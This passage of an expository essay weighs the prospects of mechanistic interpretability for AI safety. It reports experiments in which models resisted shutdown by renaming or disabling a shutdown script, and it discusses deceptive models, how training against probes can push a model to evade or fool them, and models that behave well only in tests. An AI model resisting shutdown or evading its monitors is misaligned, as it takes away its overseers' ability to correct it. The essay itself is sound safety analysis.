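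Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs to researchers who don't know what they are looking for. Students studying why models make things up came across features that were active only for people and things the model had learned facts about. When they amplified or suppressed such features, the model made up answers about unfamiliar things or answered easy questions with "I don't know". To use a probe, someone would have had to think of the concept first. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to find flaws in their own data, such as a set of prompts that tended to end in brackets, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws about as well without SAEs.

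### The shutdown case

The team's favourite example of trying the simple thing first doesn't involve examining the model's internals. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the team investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

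In DeepMind's version, the model fetches the problems one at a time with a command. With the third problem comes a message that the next use of the command will shut the model down, before it can submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it used the command immediately. They ran 1,000 episodes of each variant:

| Variant | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
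| User says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| User says that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the problem look worse than it was, because the other 93% includes episodes where the model only tried to save its work or submit early. But even after the user told it to allow a shutdown, it sometimes renamed the script or removed permission to run it.

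The researchers read what the model had written just before it disobeyed. In the second variant, it always said that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress, and in 89% of the disobedient episodes it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Nanda compares this to a coding agent that postpones a laptop's overnight update because it is ten minutes from finishing, which is probably what the owner would want. The researchers tested this explanation with the clearer instruction in the third variant, and the disobedience disappeared. The same instruction worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each.

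This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused most of the resistance in this setting, and that reading and rewriting text was enough to discover this. It doesn't show that the models have no preference for staying on. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and it might be much higher in a slightly different setting. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced the resistance without eliminating it, and Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording.

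One critic replied that the team had explained away the interesting part. A model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and this one apparently followed that reasoning until a more explicit instruction outweighed it. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help a model finish its work. A member of the team answered that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it, but a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next would be much more worrying. The experiment provides evidence mainly about goals that come from the prompt.

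The case is also weak evidence that people can do without internal methods in general, because it depended on the model writing down its reasons. Nanda told Wiblin about models that were asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, then asked again with the order reversed, and sometimes said yes to both. They justified each answer without mentioning the order. He thinks written reasoning is still informative on hard tasks, where a model may need it to keep track of intermediate steps, but he calls this fragile. Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to manage without written reasoning suggests that he is right about the fragility.

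### Would this crowd out discoveries?

The top comment on the team's December post is by a researcher who works on a theory of agency. He objects to asking how each project will have an impact, especially within ten years. Like Olah, he thinks curiosity is a better guide, and he doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change.

The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be. They want some researchers to do it, but think people enjoy it so much that there will always be more of it than its value justifies, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. That argument depends on how researchers are currently split between the two kinds of work, and the team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

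Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which had five people at the time, takes a looser approach. It picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries things until it understands it. Lindsey likes objective tasks as a final check but finds them less helpful along the way. One of his projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to this character. This gave them their first practical question, which was whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind grants that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task from the start.

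Even the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the DeepMind team's main example of useful work without deep understanding, started when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model to believe it was in real use. DeepMind explains that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is among the first to study the internals of new models, where there is plenty left to find. Most researchers have neither advantage, so the team thinks they still need the deadlines. This seems sensible advice for newcomers, but it also means that some of the best results credited to the pragmatic approach came from people who didn't follow its rules.

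### Can researchers game their own tests?

When people work hard to improve their score on a measure, it tends to stop measuring what they wanted. For example, a lie detector might respond only when a model writes a statement such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of such statements and miss every model that lies without making them. In one well-known auditing game, investigators had to find a model's hidden goal, but they also had its training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. A good search of the data could solve the task, but it wouldn't help with a model that had developed a goal by itself.

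The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways that progress on the task could fail to bring progress on the goal, and to replace the task when that happens. Researchers have to notice when it happens, which is hard when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. Avoiding proxy tasks wouldn't solve the problem, though. SAE reconstruction accuracy was also a proxy, and the team spent months improving it before asking whether it was a good one.

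A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less than ambitious ones. If developers use an internal signal to decide which models to keep or how to change them, they favour models that hide the signal. A deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. This is an advantage if researchers find such explanations in time.

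### The charge that it fails at both

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that the approach combines the drawbacks of trying to understand a model and of trying to improve some safety metric by any means. Researchers who use internal tools and judge them by the metric have to do the extra work of looking inside the model, then compete with black-box methods that avoid it. The work that survives is the work that improved the metric, and it may not have taught anyone anything about the model. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turn an activation into a text description and rebuild the activation from that text. An NLA doesn't show which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and it can describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain.

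The cost argument applies well to SAEs, which are expensive to train, but much less to probes and steering vectors, which are often cheaper than having another model read everything. The team also doesn't need interpretability to outperform black-box methods, since it would use a black-box method whenever one works better. On the whole, its researchers have given up any commitment to interpretability, which makes their record harder to use as evidence that studying a model's internals is useful. Some of their successes, like the shutdown case, came from careful experiments by people who used to do interpretability.

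*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both camps, proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. An assistant might learn to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Researchers could check these predictions objectively, and to predict well, the assistant would have to learn a lot about the model's internal structure. In one design, the first half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the second half answers people's questions using only that list. People can inspect the list, but they would still rely on the assistant for most of the understanding.

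## The case against investing heavily in reverse engineering

Some critics think that people who want AI to be safe should spend most of their money and talent on something other than reverse engineering. Some of them doubt that anyone can reverse-engineer a large model, and others doubt that success would remove the main dangers. Finding readable circuits in a very large model would be strong evidence against the first doubt but would do little to address the second.

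### Complex systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are complex systems. Such systems have a huge number of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and some of their behaviour appears only once there are enough parts. Scientists usually study them through high-level regularities. For example, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking single molecules, and few psychologists would explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution.

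Hendrycks and Hiscott also question whether a model's reasoning consists of steps that people could follow. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another, because the choice depended on many small influences they never noticed. The essay quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who pointed out in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have found them long ago.

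The comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks because training gives the parts of a network different functions. Forecasters can replace molecules with averages such as temperature and pressure because one molecule is much like another. In the verb experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of some 460,000 neurons controlled the choice between "does" and "do", and averaging over all the neurons would have hidden this.

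Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that we can't learn much from single components, because models often behave much the same overall even when researchers remove whole layers. But a model can lose one particular ability while behaving normally overall, so its parts may still have identifiable functions.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but people can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could condense the weights into a paragraph. If it were possible, they add, developers could probably have made the model far smaller in the first place.

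This argument is convincing if the explanation has to account for everything the model does. A description that lets a reader work out the model's output for every input is a program that computes those outputs, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. For example, a model that can name the capital of every country has to store the capitals somewhere, and a complete description of the model has to include them too.

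Most safety questions have much shorter answers than a full explanation of the model. A probe can detect the trigger for insecure code without explaining the rest of the model, just as a computer can check whether a terabyte of text contains a particular sentence without summarising the text. But somebody has to know what to look for. Searching for "anything alarming", which is roughly what a full diagnostic scan would have to do, is much harder.

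An explanation also doesn't have to be short enough for one person to remember. Programmers don't remember all the code of an operating system, but they can look up the part they need. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe individual neurons, then tested the descriptions, for example by using them to predict when a neuron would fire. Fifty words on each of Llama's neurons would come to 23 million words. One person would need about 1,500 hours to read them, but a program could search them in seconds, and they would take up less than 1% of the space of the weights. The catalogue would still have to cover how the neurons work together, and people would have to trust the AI agents that wrote it.

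Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compression loses rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If a model answers a billion requests a day, an explanation that predicts its behaviour on 99.9% of them still fails on a million, and people who want to misuse the model will look for those failures.

How much a short explanation loses depends on where the exceptions come from. In the triangle example, interference disturbs the reading of a rare concept in about 2% of cases, but researchers can tell from the geometry which cases go wrong and by how much, without describing each one. But if the exceptions come from thousands of unrelated rules of thumb, as Google DeepMind's researchers suspect they do in the messy part of a network, each needs its own description. High-level summaries have the same problem and usually leave out even more, so the loss of rare cases is a poor reason to prefer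 them.

### Is it quicker to run the model?

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from November 2022, draws on ecology to suggest that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings is probably computationally irreducible, as many ecosystems are. This means that the only way to find out what the system will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is different, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working through every moment in between. A system can be irreducible even if its rules are simple, nothing about it is random, and people know its starting point exactly. If an advanced AI system is irreducible, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in its surroundings, and its internals offer no shortcut.

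A rule for whole numbers shows what this would and wouldn't rule out: if a number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one; stop at 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. The obvious way to discover this is to carry out the steps. But no amount of running the rule would prove that an odd number never comes directly after another odd number, whatever the starting number. Anyone who reads the rule can see this, because three times an odd number plus one is always even.

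Interpretability researchers mostly look for facts of this second kind, though a network's rule is vastly longer and harder to read. A commenter on the essay pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knew how it worked could predict that it would win. Another objected that the argument would also imply that people can't predict one another, when they do so reasonably well from each other's goals and habits.

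The essay's author agreed that knowing a system's goals would be very useful, but doubted that predictions based on limited data would hold in untested conditions. Another commenter replied that no science except fundamental physics can guarantee that its predictions will. Simplified models transfer to new conditions well in chemistry but badly in ecology, and it is hard to know in advance which field interpretability will resemble.

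Running the model is also a poor way to answer some questions. To test whether a model would betray its developers if it had the chance, the developers must either give it the chance or convince it that it has one. Replying to a commenter, the essay's author suggested sealed test environments, like the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. That seems sensible, but a model may recognise the test environment and behave well only while it is there.

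A harder objection to answer, from the same discussion, is that some dangers may come from how a system interacts with the rest of the world and so would not be present in its internals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a swarm, and scanning a single agent beforehand might not have revealed anything like a plan to attack.

### The field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and they call the returns "roughly nonexistent". One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Other examples include SAEs and two studies of the language models BERT and Chinchilla, in which the explanations held up only partly.

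As a judgement of practical benefits, this criticism was harsh but defensible in May 2025, and Google DeepMind's change of direction later that year supported it. It is less fair to reverse engineering in particular, because saliency maps were never meant to explain a model's mechanism.

The returns since then have been modest but no longer close to zero. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

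People disagree about how close this brings the field to explaining whole models. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, though Potts, who has defended the field against sceptics, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because researchers might be able to describe most neurons one by one and still understand very little of what those neurons do together.

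A poor record is also only limited evidence that a field will fail. One participant in an earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, thought the work explained too little of models' performance to be anywhere near its ambitious goals, but he still found it hard to be very confident that a new field wouldn't work.

### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative. Researchers start with a property, such as honesty, and look for the corresponding pattern of activity across many neurons, which they can then amplify or suppress. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have made them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses. They want developers to set safety goals and engineer models' representations to meet those goals, without first working out the underlying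 mechanisms.

This approach is still interpretability, since it studies what happens inside a model, and Hendrycks and Hiscott call it that. It uses much the same tools that Google DeepMind's team favours, such as probes and steering vectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott also agree with Amodei that an MRI-like scan would be useful, as long as nobody expects it to trace a model's thoughts neuron by neuron. They disagree with him mainly about how the field should divide its effort.

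Researchers who work top-down still have to know what the patterns they find represent. A commenter on *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* worries that someone trying to make a model nicer might instead strengthen its tendency to look nice to people. Both tendencies could produce the same behaviour while people are watching. To tell them apart, researchers might have to work bottom-up on that one pattern, though not on the whole model, tracing what produces it and what the model uses it for.

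### Would a complete inventory reveal the danger?

Even if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might not be able to tell which ones were dangerous. Segerie (2023) makes this objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a review of 20 ways Nanda had suggested interpretability could help. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising guns. A model's awareness of its own situation probably depends on ordinary features, such as those for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing these features would make the model less capable.

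Reverse engineering may also fail to find a deceptive model's plan because the model has not formed one. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, who argued that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception all the time. If it has never had an opportunity to seize power, it may never have worked out what it would do with one, just as a factory's cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

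These are good objections to judging features one at a time. Circuits would help with the gun, because they show what the model does once it has recognised one. They would help less with a plan the model has yet to make. Researchers would have to simulate the situation that prompts the plan, perhaps by altering the model's activations until it behaved as if the opportunity had come. Segerie was himself fairly hopeful about a method of this kind, which searches for small changes to the activations that make a model misbehave and trains the model to resist them. But he notes that this resistance doesn't guarantee that a model won't become deceptive.

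Segerie adds that understanding a dangerous thing doesn't make it safe. Physicists know how atomic bombs work, but the bombs are still a threat. He would rather developers built models that reason in plain English, which people can monitor more easily than activations. He thought it about 60% likely that the first human-level systems would have to reason in text that people could largely follow. That approach looks less reliable now that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do much more without writing its reasoning down.

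### From seeing a bad plan to building a better system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complains in *AGI Ruin* that pictures of a model's attention don't answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He doesn't think the answer would save anyone either. If developers learned that a moderately powerful system was planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a very powerful one that wasn't. If they refused to run theirs, he expects that a less careful company would destroy the world two years later, and humanity would only be "dying with more dignity".

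*The limited upside of interpretability* quotes Yudkowsky as calling interpretability research "exceptional in the field". His reason is that he sees so few other research directions that might lead to anything important.

How much a diagnosis is worth depends on how often developers can produce a safe model at all. Take the check imagined earlier, which clears 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones, and a company that trains new models until one passes. If one training run in five produces an honest model, the chance that the model that passes is honest is

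(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.70

The check raises the company's chances from 20% to 70%. If only one run in a thousand produces an honest model, the same calculation gives about 1%. Yudkowsky believes nobody has a method for making a very powerful system safe. If he is right, the check can do little more than give the company a reason to stop. People who think today's training often works, or nearly does, should value the check much more.

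Telling a company to stop is also more useful if other companies stop too. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda said he wants researchers to study worrying behaviour in real models and find out whether it should concern people. A clear finding might persuade a board to cancel a release, or a government to restrain the careless company in Yudkowsky's story. So far, though, the evidence that led Amodei to call for a slowdown has come from what AI systems did. Outsiders may always find an attack in the news more persuasive than a pattern of activations. Nanda also hopes that developers who can be fairly sure one generation of models isn't sabotaging them can be more confident about the next, though he is far from certain.

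### Using a diagnosis in training

Developers can also use what they find to train the next model differently. The crudest way is to punish a model whenever a detector fires. Yudkowsky objects that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The reason is easiest to see in the quantity that such training tries to make small:

task error + λ(w · h)²

Suppose a probe reads one direction in a model's activations, and training punishes the model when the probe detects a concept there. If the model stores the concept as (1, 0) and the probe reads the first number, the punishment disappears when the model stops using the concept. It also disappears if the model stores the concept as (0, 1) and later layers learn to read it there. When the concept is useful for the task, dropping it makes the model worse, but moving it may not. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So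 Far* gives the example of punishing a model for using the concept of race. A model that can think about race is better at predicting text about race, so the reward for prediction works against the punishment even if the model doesn't intend to evade the probe.

Goodfire has tried to avoid this problem by running its probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training can't rewrite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI 177 Part 2*, considers this an improvement but still a risk, because with enough training the new model could learn to make the probes on the frozen copy give false readings. He doubts that Goodfire's experiment applied enough training pressure to cause a serious problem.

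A safer approach is to trace a fault to particular training data, remove the data, train again, and examine the result with a detector that played no part in training. Training new models until one passes, as in the calculation above, also favours models that fool the detector. But the effect is far weaker when developers choose among a handful of models than when training makes many thousands of small adjustments, each making the detector slightly less likely to flag the model. These replies weaken the claim that seeing a problem doesn't help to fix it, provided that developers can find the cause and that their methods sometimes produce a safe model.

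### Could understanding speed up AI?

Segerie suspects that insights into models will do more for capabilities than for safety. Developers can easily measure a model's speed and accuracy, but they have no comparably clear measure of safety. Potts counts the discovery of induction heads among the field's successes because it led to better architectures, and Segerie cites it as a warning for the same reason. Segerie thinks translating GPT-4 into ordinary modular code would be very dangerous, because it would allow many improvements and perhaps let AI systems improve themselves. He quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who urged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

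Interpretability research seems to have accelerated AI only a little so far. The architectures that induction heads inspired have not replaced the transformer. Segerie's other example is a method for making models answer faster, which closely resembles the logit lens, an interpretability tool that reads a model's provisional prediction from an intermediate layer. But he notes that the paper on the faster method doesn't cite the logit lens. And if the returns from interpretability were close to nothing, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, it can't have accelerated AI much.

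The worry would grow if reverse engineering began to succeed. Publication might also help models evade the tools, since models learn from text on the internet. *The limited upside of interpretability* argued that researchers should keep their plans offline for this reason, though many researchers disagreed. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check what a company says about its own models, or to find mistakes in its methods.

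### What else the money could buy

Segerie objects to heavy investment largely because people could be doing other work instead. He reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at a 2023 training programme in AI safety were about interpretability, and he would have preferred more work on regulation, tests for dangerous capabilities and coordination between developers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved effort away from full reverse engineering, though mostly to other technical safety work.

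Segerie, Hendrycks and Hiscott don't want the research to end. Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut its resources in proportion to its results and plan for safety assuming it will fail. Their advice about planning is easier to accept than the cut, because a company can fund research that is unlikely to succeed without relying on it when deciding whether to release a model.

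## What the comparisons with biology and medicine do and do not support

Much of the argument about interpretability relies on comparisons with the life sciences. Optimistic researchers compare interpretability tools to microscopes and MRI scans, while Hendrycks and Hiscott appeal to biology and psychology to argue for a top-down approach. Such comparisons can suggest methods worth trying, but they are a reason to expect success only if models resemble organisms or patients in the relevant ways.

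### Grown, not built

Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead compares it to evolution, which produces intricate organisms from simple principles. Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the paper's co-authors at Anthropic, compares studying a model to studying a mouse. In O'Reilly's podcast interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, he explains that his team switches off part of a model to see what it stops doing, which is a normal way to find out how a mouse works but one that hardly anyone would use to analyse a program.

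In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that people should investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as they would organisms, using strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition splits an ability into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the ability.

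Their example is a study by Olah's team of how an image model called InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, then sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines and those for curves. They traced the connections back from the curve neurons and found that the model combines simple edges into lines and early curves, and combines those into full curves. To check whether the neurons were responding only to particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves, and varying the colour and fill made no difference. One researcher also built a similar circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its method can be described in a few sentences.

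For these strategies to work on language models, training has to produce parts with stable functions, as natural selection does. Growth doesn't guarantee this. Amodei's list of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail includes brains and economies, but also snowflakes, which grow without forming functional parts. The curve circuit shows that some networks do have such parts. But it was found in InceptionV1, which was a favourable case because it is an image model whose design suits the way pictures are made up of simpler shapes.

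Language models resemble organisms in at least one way besides how they came about. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "Texas" features. Biologists call this arrangement, in which a direct route reinforces an indirect one, a coherent feedforward loop, and it is common in living things.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their top-down approach in AI Frontiers by pointing out that nobody could understand an organism by starting from subatomic particles. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because life scientists don't treat any single level of description as the true one. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple event to someone studying a reflex but a complicated process to someone studying the channels in the neuron's membrane.

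Williams and colleagues also draw on neuroscience to argue that researchers can't work out what a part is for without knowing what it contributes to behaviour. So biology gives little support for studying only a model's parts or only its behaviour.

### A radio, a microprocessor and a worm

Biologists have doubts about their own methods. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his colleagues trying to find out why an old transistor radio had stopped working. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that removing a certain wire stopped the music, trace the wire to the aerial, and name the aerial the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would then find a radio that played without its aerial but needed a different part. The two groups would argue until somebody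 noticed a switch that set which of the two parts the radio used.

Lazebnik thought this approach would repair some radios. If one component has burnt out, it looks different from its counterpart in a working radio, so the biologists can replace it. But if several adjustable components are slightly out of tune, each looks normal and has all its connections, so the biologists will probably never fix the radio.

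A language model consists almost entirely of adjustable components, since training sets every weight. Some faults may be in one place, like a burnt-out part, but others may come from small errors in a great many weights. Unlike Lazebnik's biologists, developers can retune all the weights at once through training, even if nobody knows which ones are wrong, as long as they can measure the fault in the model's outputs. This works well for bad arithmetic but much less well for deception, the fault developers most need to diagnose.

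Lazebnik blamed the biologists' language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities, so another engineer can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. Biologists instead drew a favourite protein with arrows to everything else. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists in that they have an exact mathematical description of every part of a network, but they lack a vocabulary for the larger units, comparable to the engineer's symbol for an amplifier.

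Lazebnik's essay was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a similar experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. The simulation included all 3,510 switching transistors and the voltage on every wire. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against how it actually works. In place of an animal's behaviours, they used the startup of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

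First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were each necessary for two games, and 186 were necessary for only one. These 186 carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happened to need and the others did not. A careless researcher might instead conclude that some of them are specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

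Recording the transistors' activity was just as misleading. Some switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Neuroscientists often infer what a neuron does from this kind of pattern. Amodei mentions the "Jennifer Aniston" neurons, which seem to respond to one person, and says researchers have found similar neurons in AI models. The chip shows why a striking response isn't enough to establish what a neuron does.

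Other methods were partly right. One method, which infers which regions influence each other, correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds results. But for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording still concluded that they had come nowhere near the understanding an electrical engineering student gets from a course.

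This failure is a serious warning for interpretability because a shortage of data doesn't explain it. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could repeat any experiment, and their simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Language model researchers are in the same position, and some of their methods are closely related to those that failed.

But the study also suggests how to do better. Starting a video game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have revealed much more if they could have isolated a single operation. Arora and colleagues did this by comparing sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Jonas and Kording also thought better theories would have helped, since people who know that a chip contains adders can look for them. They suggest that we understand a part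 well when we could replace it with an artificial one, and the handmade curve circuit comes close to meeting this standard.

People who doubt that a complete map brings understanding often mention *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete diagram of the connections between these neurons in 1986, but forty years later nobody can fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. Destroying a single neuron can markedly change that behaviour, and the diagram alone doesn't explain why.

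The worm gives less reason than the chip to doubt that language models can be understood. Its wiring diagram leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs, as well as chemical signals that spread outside the mapped connections, so it shows that an incomplete description isn't enough for prediction. A language model's weights and the program that runs them leave out nothing of this kind, and anyone who has them can reproduce the model's computation on any input. The chip is the closer comparison, because its description was complete enough to simulate the whole system and still didn't explain it.

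### The microscope

Lindsey and colleagues hope that their tools will do for models what the microscope did for biology when it revealed cells. They suggest that features are the building blocks of a model's computation, as cells are of an organism. They add that this shouldn't be taken too literally, because features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

The comparison supports exploring without a theory. The first people to look through microscopes didn't know what they would find, and Lindsey and colleagues try to make as few assumptions as possible for the same reason. They judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible, and their method has done fairly well by that standard, since they report many results that surprised them. However, they didn't record their predictions beforehand, so the surprise is their own impression.

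Even in biology, microscope users can be wrong to assume that what they see is in the specimen. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers using electron microscopes saw folded structures inside bacteria, named them mesosomes and proposed functions for them. Later work indicated that the structures were artefacts of the way the researchers had prepared the bacteria.

Interpretability tools have more ways to produce such artefacts. Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a replacement model trained to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then simplified the results by hand. They treat the circuits as hypotheses and test them by changing activations in the original model. This is a sensible precaution, similar to a biologist preparing a second sample by a different method to check whether a structure is still there.

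Interpretability methods also resemble microscopes in having a limited field of view. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they think they saw only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They warn against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits. An audit that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe, because there is a good chance that the method would have missed the relevant computation. Similarly, a pathologist who finds cancer cells on a slide has learned something important, but can infer little from a clean slide about tissue that nobody sampled.

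### The MRI

This is why Amodei wants something more like an MRI than a microscope. A doctor can use an MRI to examine a large part of the body in one session and may find a problem nobody suspected.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that MRI scans can show blood flow and the brain areas associated with certain tasks, but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. They take this as an argument for working top-down. Their objection applies to functional MRI, which researchers use to study brain activity. Doctors look for tumours with MRI scans that show anatomy, and these are useful without revealing thoughts.

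The objection is stronger than this suggests, because much of what Amodei wants to detect, such as a tendency to lie, is closer to a thought than to a tumour. People have tried to use functional MRI as a lie detector, without much success in court. In 2012 a US appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a scan that a defendant had offered as evidence of his honesty. Researchers can see far more of a model than an MRI shows of a brain, so they may eventually do better, but the success of MRI in hospitals is not evidence that they will.

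Hospital scans are useful partly because radiologists know what healthy and diseased tissue looks like. They have compared a huge number of scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Nobody has a similar collection of checked results for language models, so it is hard to say how often a scan of a model would be wrong.

A test's errors matter a great deal when the fault it looks for is rare, as doctors know from screening healthy people. In an invented example, AI agents carry out 100,000 tasks and secretly sabotage 1 in every 1,000. A check of the agents' internals has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it catches 90% of the sabotage, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly clears 99% of the honest work.

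| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest work | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The check raises 1,089 alarms, but only 90 of them, about 8%, are real. The other 999 are false, because the check wrongly flags 1% of honest tasks and there are so many of them. For half of the alarms to be real, its specificity would have to be about 99.91%.

The check is still useful. A task that raises no alarm has only about a 1 in 9,900 chance of being sabotage, down from 1 in 1,000. Developers could also investigate the 1,089 flagged tasks much more easily than all 100,000. A second, equally accurate check with independent errors would confirm 81 of the real cases and leave about 10 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. Doctors similarly follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. But a biopsy examines the tissue itself, and developers may have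 no second check that is so much more reliable than the first.

The result also depends on how common the fault is. If agents sabotaged one task in five, about 96% of the same check's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows how common deception is, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about how likely a deception alarm is to be correct.

A full diagnostic scan faces a further difficulty, because it looks for many problems at once. Suppose it tests a sound model for 100 different faults, with a 99% chance of a correct all-clear on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

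1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Whole-body scans of healthy people cause the same trouble. They often find harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. A company whose scanner raises false alarms on most of its problem-free models might soon start to ignore it.

### Treating the patient and scanning again

Amodei compares the cycle of scanning and retraining a model to a doctor's use of MRI, first to diagnose a disease and then to see how well a drug is working.

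Ameisen is more cautious about treatment. When his team finds a fault in a model, it still has to improve the model by training it on different examples, whereas a programmer who finds a mistake with a debugger can correct that line of code. He compares this to studying a developing child's brain when the only possible treatment is a change to the school curriculum. The researchers might see exactly what is wrong and still have to guess how much extra maths would correct it.

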